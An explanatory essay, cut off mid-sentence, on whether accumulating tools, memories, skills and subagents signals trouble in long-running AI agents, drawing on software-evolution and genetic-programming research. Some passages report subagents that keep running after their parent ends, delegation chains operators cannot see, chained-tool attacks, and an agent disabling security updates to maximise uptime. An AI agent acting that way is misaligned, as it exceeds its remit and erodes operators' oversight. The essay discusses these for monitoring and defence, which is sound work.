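# Accumulating tools, memories and subagents in long-running AI agents: is it a warning sign?

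## What agents accumulate, and what a warning sign has to do

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software (called the harness) carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Some agents complete one task and stop. Others stay in service for weeks or months, looking after a codebase or somebody's email, and accumulate parts such as connections to outside services, notes on past work, procedures they wrote for themselves, and helper agents. Many of these parts have no obvious job. Whether an overseer should treat such growth as a warning sign depends on what the parts are, what "no obvious job" means, and how reliable a warning has to be before anyone acts on it.

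### One task, followed through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read: standing instructions, a note on what the agent may touch, the current folder, a list of tools and, at the end, the request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. Here it produces a call to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

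A tool is a function the agent can call. Codex comes with some tools, such as one that runs shell commands, and users add others, usually through MCP servers. These are programs that offer a bundle of tools over the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. Bolin's sample tool list includes a weather forecast tool from such a server, and the tool's description goes into the prompt even when the task is to draw a diagram. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but it doesn't do this for MCP tools, which need their own safeguards.

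The prompt grows with every step, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the text passes a threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter version. Anything that has to outlast the session must be stored outside the prompt. Each session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context window. Knowledge carries over through instructions that people write and notes that the agent writes itself, both of which load at the start of every conversation. A collection of such saved notes or records is called a memory store.

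Suppose the diagram took several attempts. The agent might save the procedure that worked as a skill, a stored package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for similar tasks. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which the agent sees only a skill's name and description until it activates the skill and loads the full text. For a large codebase, the agent might also start a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task. In Anthropic's version, the subagent works independently and returns its results. Anthropic has also run coding sessions of several hours in which one agent planned, another built and another evaluated. Here, "component" means any tool, skill, stored memory, subagent or separate module of code.

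None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but the agent still changes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that an agent's effective state keeps shifting as it compresses its history, searches a growing memory and revises stored facts. By the third month, the agent is no longer quite the same system that was tested on its first day.

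### How the parts build up

Memory grows because writing a note is easier than reconciling it with the old ones. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a guide to a clean-up feature, describes an agent's writes to its memory as "local and incremental", so the store gathers duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. The clean-up job reads the store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a reorganised copy, leaving the original unchanged in case the user dislikes the result. Other records grow by design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a session log that only gets longer, so that the harness can go back to events that compaction removed from the prompt.

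Skills pile up in much the same way when the agent writes them. According to *Curator*, Nous Research's manual for a maintenance routine in its Hermes agent, Hermes saves a skill each time it solves a novel problem, and without upkeep the folder fills with "dozens of narrow near-duplicates". *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, calls a library that accepts every candidate skill an "unfiltered append-only store". Li also distinguishes skills from tools. The agent may propose, test and revise a skill itself, whereas a tool comes from outside and the agent decides only when to call it. The same Python function can be either. A growing skill library may therefore reflect the agent's own decisions, while a growing tool list mostly reflects decisions made by people.

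People add tools for good reasons. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to build their setup over time, adding a piece when a recognisable trigger occurs. If the agent gets a convention wrong twice, for example, the user writes it into the instructions file. This is sensible advice, but it also suggests why setups grow and don't shrink. Problems prompt users to add things, and nothing similar prompts them to remove a tool they don't need. Users also add tools in bundles. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security analysis of 10,121 MCP servers, found 90,200 tools among them, or about nine per server. Bolin notes that a server can also change its tool list mid-conversation, without any new decision by the user. Nor is growth limited by supply. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Skills-Bench* that one public site went from about 90,000 installable skills in early 2026 to more than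 1.55 million in September.

Subagents are a slightly different case because they are running processes and ought to end. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent, and its manual page *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* says that a child agent carries on after its parent finishes, yields or times out. Only an explicit stop or a loss of access rights ends it early. The default limits are five active children per session and five levels of nesting, but each child that starts its own children gets a separate allowance. OpenClaw normally stops counting a run as active after two hours if it cannot confirm that anything is executing, and the manual cautions that the counts do not prove a run is still alive. Other processes can also be left running. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances*, a user describes finding orphaned MCP processes after trying subagents.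 A report on Google's developer forum, *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, describes the same leak in the coding tool Antigravity, where processes accumulated until the machine ran out of memory. These two users' accounts show that the leak happens but not how often.

### Four meanings of "no clear function"

The plainest meaning is that the agent has never used the component, or has not used it within some stated period. Hermes keeps suitable counts of how often the agent views, uses and edits a skill, but the result still depends on the period chosen. Nous Research gives default limits of 14 days before a skill counts as stale and 30 before it is archived, but elsewhere on the same page gives 30 and 90. The longer limits would flag far fewer skills in the same library. An unused skill may also be worth keeping, such as a procedure for restoring a lost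 database, which should go unused for years. The manual calls zero uses "absence of evidence", and the routine exempts any skill that a scheduled job refers to, even if the job is paused.

A component can also be in constant use and make no difference to results. Finding this out requires running the same task with and without the component, as Han and colleagues did for 98 public software-engineering skills. They wrote ten tasks for each skill and ran every task once with the skill loaded and once without it, under each of four combinations of harness and model. They detected no reliable effect for 92 of the 98 skills. Four helped and two did harm, and the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Ten tasks per skill can miss small effects, and Han and colleagues note that an undetected effect may not be zero. But the two scores were identical in 69% of the paired runs.

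Even that verdict holds only for a given setup. Between two harnesses running the same model, 40 of the 98 skills switched from apparent help to apparent harm or back. Some of that is surely noise, since most of the effects were close to zero. But Cheng and colleagues found something similar on a different benchmark, where, on 37% of tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate under some model-harness pairs and lowered it under others. A part's function depends on the system around it, so a part can lose its function without changing. For example, Anthropic's engineers made a harness reset the context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this habit, so Anthropic described the resets as "dead weight" for that model.

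An item is a duplicate only in relation to another item. Cheng and colleagues removed extra copies of skills whose text was identical apart from formatting, which shrank a marketplace collection by 7%, from 40,412 skills to 37,596. That method leaves every near-duplicate in place. Either copy may be useful and in frequent use, and it is redundant only while the other exists, so a rule that deletes both also removes the function they provided.

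Last, a component may have no recorded purpose or owner. An illustrative status report in the Nous Research manual lists 43 skills under the routine's management and 112 with no provenance marker, 34 of which are older than the marker. Any of the 112 could be the skill the agent relies on most. Li would ask for more than a name in the file, because ordinary version control shows who changed a skill and when, but not which experience or test justified adding it.

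These tests give different results because each uses a different record: usage logs, controlled comparisons, the components' contents, or their documentation. For example, an agent might load a deployment skill daily even though the engineer who wrote it has left the company. The skill passes the usage test, but it has no owner, and it has no effect if the current model already knows the steps. The database-restore skill is documented and unique but unused. A rule that prunes idle components would delete the restore skill and keep the deployment skill, which is close to the worst available choice.

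### Four harms that growth might signal

The most direct harm from accumulation is lower performance. Li concludes from the surveyed experiments that a growing skill library eventually adds distractors faster than it adds utility. One form of this is skill shadowing, in which performance drops because other skills draw the agent away from the right one. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar failure in memory, where entries that resemble the one the agent needs crowd it out, and the agent keeps producing fluent, well-formed answers with the wrong value in them.

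An agent can become more exposed to attack without getting worse at its job. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, every component widens the attack surface, the set of points through which an attacker could reach or influence the system. Even an idle tool counts if the agent can still call it. Tools can also be combined in an attack. *Agent Smith in Action* demonstrates one in which one tool writes a file and another executes it, and argues that analysts must examine chains of tools as well as single ones. Ten tools make 90 ordered pairs and a hundred make 9,900. Most pairs are presumably harmless, but they still have to be checked. What the tools do also matters. According to a study by Stein, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model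 Context Protocol Applications* (2026), tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Unsafe behaviour here means harm the agent does with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots because it was told to maximise a system's uptime. Accumulation could plausibly contribute to such behaviour, since an agent with more tools can chain them in more sequences that nobody anticipated, but this is a hypothesis to test.

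The remaining harm is that people stop understanding what the agent is doing. Agents may start secondary tasks and subagents through delegation chains that operators cannot always see, and the logs may be too long and repetitive to help. Such an agent might be accurate and secure today, but nobody could tell if that changed, so this harm also makes the others worse.

Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. Thirty forgotten tools that the agent rarely sees may have no effect on performance and still give an attacker thirty ways in. A store full of near-identical notes may ruin recall without offering an attacker much that is new.

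### Cause or symptom

If agents with 300 tools fail more often than agents with 30, the tools themselves may be the cause, because they distract the model or expose it to attack. The extra tools may instead be a sign of neglect, if the people in charge have stopped pruning tools, reading logs and reviewing permissions. Or the agents with more tools may do more work, and harder work, which gives them more chances to fail.

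Pruning reduces the harm if growth causes it, but if growth is a symptom of neglect, pruning removes the evidence and leaves the neglect. Only an experiment that changes the number of components and holds the rest fixed can show which is the case. Growth can still be a warning sign without causing trouble, as long as the two reliably occur together, which a survey of deployed agents could in principle show.

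A warning sign that is only a symptom can easily become unreliable. Once operators know that a reviewer counts components, they can schedule a job that trims the count without fixing the underlying problem. Similarly, according to the Hermes manual, a large library can look fully curated even though the curation routine may not touch most of it. A small memory store isn't necessarily healthy either, because the agent may have summarised away facts it would need later. Zhu and colleagues distinguish decline that comes with accumulation from decline that follows particular events, including maintenance itself.

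### How good an alarm has to be

A risk signal is something observable for which later trouble is more likely when it is present than when it is absent. Meeting this definition isn't enough to make a signal useful, which also depends on four quantities. Sensitivity is the share of agents heading for failure that trigger the signal. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other agents that trigger it. The base rate is the share of all agents that are heading for failure. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure.

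Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 long-running agents, 10% are heading for serious failure. Rapid growth in components shows up in 80% of those and in 40% of the rest. The signal therefore fires in 80 of the 100 doomed agents and in 360 of the 900 sound ones, and the probability that an agent with an alarm is in real trouble is

$$\frac{80}{80+360} \approx 18\%.$$

An alarm raises the probability from 10% to about 18%. More than four alarms in five are false, so they would be a very poor basis for switching agents off. Without an alarm, the probability drops to 20 in 560, or 3.6%. The alarms are useful to a reviewer with limited time, who can inspect 440 agents instead of 1,000 and still reach 80 of the 100 that matter.

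Perfect sensitivity would raise the chance that a flagged agent is heading for failure from 18% to only about 22%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 40% to 5% would raise it to 64%. If only 1% of agents were heading for failure, an agent flagged by the original signal would have a 2% chance of being one of them. Since nearly any agent in long service gathers components, false alarms are probably the main difficulty for every measure based on growth alone.

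How early a warning sign has to appear depends on the harm. A measure that counts tools as idle after 30 days without use can't flag a tool until a month after it was last used. That delay may be acceptable when a memory store is slowly getting crowded, but a malicious MCP server can do its damage the day it is installed, when the number of components has risen by only one.

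## Records of ordinary software: does complexity grow, and does it predict faults?

Few AI agents have been in use for more than a year or two, but programmers have kept records of ordinary software since the 1960s. Researchers have used those records to study whether a program that stays in use keeps growing, whether it gets harder to understand as it grows, and whether that leads to faults. Their answers give a first idea of what we could learn by counting an agent's components.

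### Lehman's laws

Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) sets out eight laws that he had been developing since the late 1960s, when he studied programming at IBM and traced the growth of its operating system, OS/360. Three of them are relevant to accumulation. The law of continuing growth is that a program must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied. The law of increasing complexity is that a program gets more complex as it evolves "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". The law of declining quality is that users come to see a program as getting worse unless its maintainers keep adapting it to a changing environment. All three apply to programs that do a job in the real world, which would include an agent that manages somebody's email.

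Lehman gave a mechanism for each. Programs grow because designers leave things out to meet a budget or a deadline, and the gaps irritate users until somebody fills them. Complexity rises because programmers make change after change, and the links between parts multiply without any pattern. Quality can decline even in a program that nobody touches, because every program contains assumptions about the world, and more of them become false as the world changes.

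The evidence behind Lehman's laws was thin. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces the first version to a single case, OS/360. Lehman later looked at other systems, but he conceded in 1996 that there had been only "five or so", with some twenty data points at best. He never claimed to have derived the laws statistically, and called them an emerging theory that drew on experience as well as data. His own follow-up project in the 1990s found support for seven of the eight laws, but lacked the data to test the remaining one, increasing complexity.

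The words "unless work is done" also make the law hard to refute, because whenever complexity falls, one can assume that somebody did the work. A proper test would have to measure the clean-up work separately from its result. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, point out that this is hard even with release notes. In earlier research they had found that programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity, and that it usually fell as a by-product of a large redesign.

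Lehman also expected growth to slow as a system ages, whether or not its maintainers work to reduce its complexity. That work leaves them less time for new features, but without it each new feature takes longer to add. So an outsider can't tell from a slowdown in growth whether a program is well maintained or has become too complex to extend easily.

### What happened when people checked

Neamtiu and colleagues ran the broadest test of the individual laws, on nine open-source C programs with 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history. The law of continuing growth held for all nine, whether the researchers counted lines, modules or definitions. Samba, which lets Windows and Unix machines share files, grew from about 5,500 lines to more than a million. Programs rarely shrank, and those that did soon resumed growing. The name server BIND, for example, dropped from 254,000 lines to 206,000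 when its developers rewrote two components.

Whether complexity grew depended on how Neamtiu and colleagues calculated it. Two of their measures were cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of different paths through a piece of code and rises with every "if" and loop, and coupling, the links between modules. Both rose in absolute terms in all nine programs. When the researchers divided each figure by the number of possible pairs of modules, cyclomatic complexity rose in only three programs and coupling in only one. A program with $N$ modules has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the modules roughly quadruples the pairs. The total number of links only doubles if each module keeps as many links as before, so the adjusted figure roughly halves and the program looks simpler than it is.

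The researchers found no support for declining quality. Neither the number of known defects nor the number per line of code showed a rising trend in any of the nine programs, and defects per line fell. They acknowledge that reported defects are an imperfect measure of quality, because a program with more users gets more bug reports. But that bias would normally make an ageing, popular program look worse, so it can't easily explain why these looked better. Selection might be a better explanation, since all nine programs were widely used and actively maintained, which excluded any that had deteriorated and lost their developers.

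Other tests also found exceptions to Lehman's laws. Herraiz and colleagues describe a 1988 thesis by Pirzada on three lines of the Unix operating system, which found that only the commercial line behaved as Lehman predicted and that the academic line's growth was accelerating. They also report that Israeli and Feitelson (2010) found continuing growth in the Linux kernel but a fall in its average cyclomatic complexity, because developers kept adding small, simple functions. *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis* suggests that earlier work supported the laws more because it mostly studied closed-source software, often only one system or a handful.

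Darcy and colleagues (2010) tracked the size and structural complexity of 108 fairly small projects on the hosting site SourceForge. They calculated complexity by multiplying coupling by lack of cohesion (how poorly the contents of a module belong together). *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) reports that complexity stayed level in 53 projects, 43 of which didn't grow either. It rose in 38 and fell in 17, and 11 of those 17 were growing at the time. So a project can become better organised as it grows, and growth alone doesn't show that complexity is rising.

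This doesn't strictly refute Lehman, since the developers of the 17 may have done the work his proviso describes. Mens describes two cases that fit this reading. A proprietary Java application that nobody restructured became more complex over its releases. A redesign of the Mozilla web browser cut its coupling, which then stayed low as the browser grew. But the SourceForge data do rule out using size as a substitute for complexity.

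In three open-source Java projects that Mens discusses, developers who simplified individual methods and classes moved the complexity up to the level of packages, and restructuring the packages moved it back down. Measuring only the level being simplified would have shown an improvement each time.

### Entropy, and what people measure with it

In 1974 Lehman's second law was about entropy, a word he borrowed from physics to suggest disorder, and he switched to "complexity" a few years later. Entropy also has an exact meaning, from Claude Shannon's theory of information. If something can turn out in $n$ ways with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its entropy in bits is

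$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The figure measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Whether it is related to disorder in a program depends on what the researcher chooses as the outcomes.

Hassan (2009), in *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes*, chose the files that programmers change. Take a program with four files and a month with 40 changes. If each file receives ten, every $p_i$ is 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. If one file receives 37 and the others one each, then

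$$H = -0.925\log_2 0.925 - 3\,(0.025\log_2 0.025) \approx 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The amount of work is the same in both months. Hassan proposed that developers can remember what happened in the second month but will lose track in the first, and that they make mistakes in a program when they have lost track of it. He cites a study of a large telephony system in which more than 35% of faults came from problems such as poor coordination of changes and lack of knowledge of the system.

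Hassan adjusted the raw formula to suit real projects, and each adjustment, though sensible, changes the score. A program with more files can reach a higher entropy, so he divided by the maximum, which puts every program on a scale from 0 to 1. The two months in the example score 1 and about 0.25. Many old programs contain files that nobody has edited for years, which would lower the score, so another version counts only recently changed files. He also weighted files by lines changed instead of the number of edits, and left out bug fixes and bookkeeping such as new copyright notices.

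Two later studies apply the same formula to the code itself. In *Applying Information Theory to Software Evolution*, Torres, Baltes and colleagues (2023) counted how often each word occurs in each file (splitting a name like "createUser" into "create" and "user") and calculated the entropy of those frequencies. They did the same for the code's grammatical structure, then added up the values across files. The total rose over time in all 25 Java projects they examined. In *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes*, Torres, Baltes and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 95 projects and more than 294,000 commits (saved sets of changes), and the total rose in nearly all the projects. They considered this consistent with the law of increasing complexity.

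That reading seems too generous, because the total is a sum over files, and adding any file with ordinary contents raises it. An exact copy of an existing file would add as many bits as the original, although it contains no new information. Finding that the total rises is therefore close to restating the law of continuing growth. The correlations in the 2025 study fit this. At the level of files, entropy correlated only weakly with length and cyclomatic complexity (0.14 and 0.13 on average), and most strongly with lines added minus lines deleted (0.61).

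Entropy per file is more informative and shows a different pattern. In 21 of the 25 projects in the first study, it climbed quickly and then levelled off. In the larger study, it levelled off in 73 projects, kept climbing in 21 and was flat throughout in one. It usually didn't start to level off until a project was 30 to 50% of the way through its recorded history. Early growth in entropy per file was therefore normal, even in projects whose maintainers later brought it under control.

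The effect of refactoring (reorganising code to make it easier to work with) on entropy is also unclear. Torres and colleagues found two studies that disagree about its effect on change entropy, Hassan's kind. Canfora and colleagues (2014) divided project histories into blocks of 500 commits and concluded that refactoring tends to lower entropy. Keenan and colleagues (2022) used blocks of 100 commits and concluded the opposite. If block size can reverse the result, a reviewer has reason to be wary of any single entropy reading.

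### Do the measures predict faults?

Hassan tested his measure, change entropy, on six large open-source projects, including the operating system FreeBSD and the database PostgreSQL. It predicted faults better than two established predictors, the number of earlier changes to a piece of code and the number of earlier faults in it. This is evidence that the pattern of changes helps predict which parts of a project will contain faults. The predictions don't cover whether the project as a whole is heading for failure, which an overseer of agents would most like to know.

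Hassan also cautioned that a jump in entropy may come from many new developers working on everything at once or from a badly tangled codebase, but that a planned redesign produces the same jump. He suggested telling them apart by duration, because entropy should fall again after a redesign, whereas in a tangled codebase it keeps rising until somebody deals with the cause. Waiting to find out uses up part of the lead time that an early warning is supposed to provide.

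The evidence for the entropy of the code itself is weaker, mainly because Torres and colleagues didn't test it against faults. In 2025 they used it to flag unusual commits and then judged by hand whether each one deserved a maintainer's attention. With the whole project history as the baseline, between 58% and 83% of the flagged commits did, depending on how strict the criterion was. The figure dropped to around 40% when they used only the most recent half of the history. Of the 320 flagged commits they examined using the whole history, about a third added features and 38 removed old or unused code, so the method also flags cleanup.

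Older complexity measures have been studied for longer, but their results are harder to interpret. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) cites work in which the number of bugs rose with cyclomatic complexity, and there are many similar findings. But longer code has both more branches, which raise cyclomatic complexity, and more room for mistakes. If every 100 lines contained ten branches and one fault, however the code was arranged, a 1,000-line file would have 100 branches and ten faults, while a 100-line file would have ten branches and one fault. Branches would appear to predict faults perfectly across these files, but would predict nothing among files of equal length.

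El Emam and colleagues (2001) showed in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* that this happens in practice. They examined which classes (units of code that bundle data with the functions that use it) in a large C++ telecommunications framework had faults that led to failures in the field. The usual complexity metrics were associated with these faults, as earlier studies had reported, but none of the metrics they studied remained associated with them after they controlled for class size.

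Controlling for length may remove some of the effect of complexity, because a class may be long precisely because it does too many things. The causal question therefore remains open. But if a complicated metric adds nothing to a count of lines, it is no more useful as a warning sign than the count. Hassan's result avoids part of this criticism, since he measured changes and outperformed two strong alternatives, but plain size wasn't one of them.

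It is also a rather weak warning that a large system has more faults than a small one, because it has more of everything. Neamtiu and colleagues found that programs grew while their defects per line fell, so average quality improved in those cases. Whether total faults or faults per line matter more depends on the use. Someone who relies on one function cares about the rate per line, but a higher total helps an attacker, who needs only one exploitable fault.

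The better predictors of faults tend to include data about people. Mens reports that researchers studying Windows Vista and the programming tool Eclipse combined the links between modules with a record of who had worked on each module. The combination correlated with defects after release significantly better than the links alone did, and better than traditional complexity metrics. This fits Hassan's reasoning that faults arise when developers lose track.

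### Unused parts are the normal condition

None of these measures shows how much of the code is unused. The best data on that come from Maven, a tool that builds Java programs and fetches the libraries they need. *A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (Soto-Valero et al., 2021) analysed 9,639 published Java packages and their 723,444 dependencies on other packages. It found that 75.1% of these dependencies were bloated, meaning that Maven ships them with the program although the program doesn't need them to build or run.

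Developers had declared few of the unnecessary dependencies themselves, and those few made up only 2.7% of all dependencies. Another 15.4% were unnecessary and inherited from the settings of a parent project, and 57% were unnecessary and transitive, meaning that another library had brought them in. The average package had about 75 dependencies, of which about 56 were unnecessary, and its developers had declared about two of those.

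Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, studied more than 830,000 packages for seven programming languages and found that packages had a high and increasing number of transitive dependencies (the dependencies of their dependencies). They warn that this makes the ecosystems fragile, and cite left-pad, a JavaScript package of just a few lines. Its sudden removal broke thousands of projects, many of which depended on it only indirectly.

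Developers often know that parts of their code are outdated or unused. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (Sridharan, Mäntylä and Rantala, 2025) found code comments admitting this in more than 21% of over 9,000 open-source repositories. One programmer wrote of some outdated items that "we'll probably keep them forever anyway for backwards compatibility". The true share of repositories with such code must be higher, because most people don't leave comments about the code they neglect. Old code occasionally causes expensive accidents, but it is too common to show by itself which projects are heading for one.

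Developers are willing to remove bloat when someone else finds it. Soto-Valero and colleagues proposed removals to well-known projects, and the maintainers accepted 18 of the 21 proposals they answered, removing 131 dependencies. This suggests that the bloat had survived because nobody was looking for it, and that its presence provides little evidence of how competent the maintainers were.

### Does removing unused code make software safer?

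Removing unneeded code, or debloating, prevents attackers from exploiting any flaws in it. In *Less is More*, Azad and colleagues (2019) tested this on four popular PHP web applications by recording which code ran during typical use and removing the rest. The applications still worked and were up to 46% smaller. The deleted code included parts associated with dozens of known vulnerabilities. The risk is that the recording misses code that users need only once a year, so the debloated program fails when they need it.

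Some attackers take over a program by stringing together short sequences of instructions that it already contains, known as gadgets, instead of bringing their own code. Researchers had therefore measured the benefit of debloating by counting how many gadgets it removed. *Is Less Really More?* (Brown and Pande, 2019) showed that this count can fall a long way while the attacker's options stay as good as before, because the few gadgets needed for an attack are still there. In some of the paper's tests, the debloated program even contained new and more useful gadgets. This can happen because removing source code changes the machine code that the compiler produces from the rest.

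So debloating can improve security, but a smaller gadget count doesn't show that it has. Brown and Pande proposed assessing the quality of the remaining gadgets instead of their number, which takes more effort than counting but measures what matters to a defender.

### What carries over to agents

Of the findings about software, the problem of false alarms probably applies best to agents. Successful programs grow, and most of the libraries a typical Java package brings in are unnecessary, so if agents resemble them, neither growth nor idle components will identify an agent in trouble. Both pick up idle components through bundled installation, since MCP servers come with tools nobody requested, much as Java libraries bring in other libraries. An idle tool that came in a bundle is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than one that somebody added individually.

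Size will confound comparisons between agents too, so a reviewer should compare agents with similar workloads, or at least look at failures per task. Lehman's account of declining quality fits agents well, perhaps better than it fitted the programs in later tests. A stored memory or skill is an assumption about the world, and it can become false while the file stays unchanged.

A reviewer could easily adapt Hassan's measure by treating each skill or memory file as a source file and calculating how widely the agent's edits are scattered across them in a given week. His reason for expecting faults may not apply to agents, because it relies on the limits of human memory, and an agent can reread all the files it is about to change. The people who oversee it can't, so scattered edits might be a better sign that people have lost track of the agent's changes than that errors are coming. That guess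 needs testing on agents, as does whether code that agents write for themselves ages like code that people write.

The programs in these studies also changed more slowly, over years and at the pace of human labour, so maintainers had time to notice a problem and plan a redesign. An agent can write a new skill after every task and rewrite its whole library overnight. Clean-up, which Lehman thought would always compete with growth, may take far less work for agents, but checking that it removed nothing important is not much easier.

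The largest difference is that an agent's unused parts can still affect what it does. A Java library that the program never calls takes up space and may give an attacker an opening, but it doesn't affect the program's ordinary calculations. The description of an unused tool, however, often sits in the agent's prompt, where the model reads it before every decision. It is also harder to know that an agent's tool will stay unused. An analyst can usually tell from the code that a Java program has no route to a given library, but an agent can use any tool on its list, and a sentence in an email may lead it to pick one tomorrow that it has ignored for a year.

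## Simulated evolution: why programs gather parts that do nothing

Programs gather useless code even when no person writes or maintains them, so the cause isn't always busy people failing to clear up, though that could explain all the unused code in ordinary software. Researchers have studied this buildup since the early 1990s in genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by copying, altering and selecting them, and have found several other causes. Some of these may also operate in agents that rewrite their own code.

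### How to breed a program

A typical run begins with a population of several hundred small, random programs. The computer runs each one on a set of test cases and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then chooses parents, favouring high scorers. For example, it may draw seven programs at random and keep the best. Crossover makes a child by replacing a random piece of one parent with a random piece of another. Mutation makes a random change to a single program. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

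Most of this research represents programs as trees. In (A AND B) OR C, the OR is the root, and the AND and C are directly below it. Crossover swaps subtrees, each consisting of a node and everything below it.

An intron is code that one could delete from a program without changing its score. For example, A OR (B AND (C AND NOT C)) gives the same answer as A alone, because "C AND NOT C" is always false, which makes the outer bracket false too. Crossover could replace B with a thousand nodes without changing the answer. In a long run, scores often level off while the programs keep growing, mostly by adding introns, and this growth is what "bloat" originally meant.

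### Why useless code spreads

Selection acts on whole programs, so useless code next to useful code spreads along with it, which is called hitchhiking. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, credit Walter Tackett with demonstrating it in genetic programming in 1994. Tackett also found that programs grew faster under stronger selection and didn't bloat at all when selection didn't depend on the score, so crossover alone isn't enough to cause bloat. Hitchhiking explains how useless code spreads, but not why its share of the program keeps rising.

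Programs might gather parts that do nothing because those parts protect against crossover. When crossover changes a program's behavior, it usually makes the program worse. Suppose the working part of a program has 20 nodes and crossover cuts at a random node. In a program of 40 nodes, half the cuts hit the working part, but in a program of 2,000 nodes, only 1% do. The padding doesn't improve the program itself, but it makes the program's children much more likely to be as good as their parent.

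Removal bias arises because introns tend to sit near the tips of the tree, in small subtrees. A crossover that removes a small subtree therefore often removes nothing of value, whereas removing a large one probably breaks something. The incoming piece can be any size, so the children that survive have usually lost a smaller piece than they gained.

For any given behaviour, long programs also far outnumber short ones, because adding an intron lengthens a program without changing what it does. Once the search stops finding improvements, it drifts among equally good programs, most of which are long.

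Swapping subtrees between programs leaves their average size unchanged but produces many tiny programs and a few very long ones. According to the crossover bias theory, programs grow because selection then discards the tiny ones, which can't solve the problem, and this raises the average size. The next round of crossover makes more tiny programs, and the average rises again when selection discards them.

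These explanations are compatible, and there is no agreement on how much each contributes.

### The size equation

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, rewrote an earlier equation for average program size to show its connection to Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology. If a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, and crossover inserts as much code as it removes on average, then

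$$E[\Delta\mu] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar f},$$

where $\mu$ is the average size of the population, $\ell$ is a program's size, $f$ is its score and $\bar f$ is the average score. The covariance is the average of size times score, minus the average size times the average score. It is positive when larger programs tend to score higher.

Take four programs with 1, 5, 7 and 11 nodes. The single node scores 1 and the others score 3 each. The average size is 6 and the average score 2.5, so

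$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f) = \frac{1+15+21+33}{4} - 6 \times 2.5 = 2.5, \qquad E[\Delta\mu] = \frac{2.5}{2.5} = 1.$$

The average program size should grow from 6 nodes to 7, although the 11-node program scores no better than the 5-node one. All the growth comes from the tiny program's poor score, as in the crossover bias theory. If all four programs scored 3, the covariance would be zero and selection would have no expected effect on size.

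Critics of Price's theorem call it a tautology. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog that explains the theorem, agrees but defends it as a useful way to organise an explanation. Applied to bloat, the theorem narrows the question to why larger programs get higher scores, which each theory of bloat has to explain.

The equation also shows how to stop the growth. Parsimony pressure means subtracting a penalty from the score for every node. To hold the average size steady, the penalty has to cancel the covariance, which requires

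$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} = \frac{2.5}{13} \approx 0.19 \text{ per node}.$$

With this penalty, the 5-node program has the best adjusted score, 2.04, and the 11-node program drops to 0.88. Poli and McPhee adjusted the penalty during the run and tightly controlled the average program size, even when they let it grow in some phases and forced it to shrink in others.

### A hundred thousand generations

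Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let bloat continue far longer than earlier researchers had. The programs had to imitate a simple circuit with six inputs, two of which select which of the other four becomes the output. In one run with 500 programs, every program was correct on all 64 input combinations by generation 312, but the programs kept growing. A typical program at generation 400 still worked perfectly, though only 111 of its 15,495 instructions (0.7%) affected the output.

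The working code sat near the root, surrounded by subtrees whose output stayed constant whatever changed beneath them. In the 500 generations after the population first reached a perfect score, crossover altered 99.6% of children only below one of these constant subtrees, where it almost never did damage. This strongly supports the protection theory. The few children that lost points mostly came from parents of below-average size, so selection kept removing the descendants of small trees. This kept the covariance in the size equation positive.

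Growth wasn't steady, though. When every program had the same score, selection had nothing to work on, and the trees sometimes shrank for many generations. Langdon proposed that bloat runs out of force when trees get so large that crossover damages less than one program per generation, which should happen at a size of roughly

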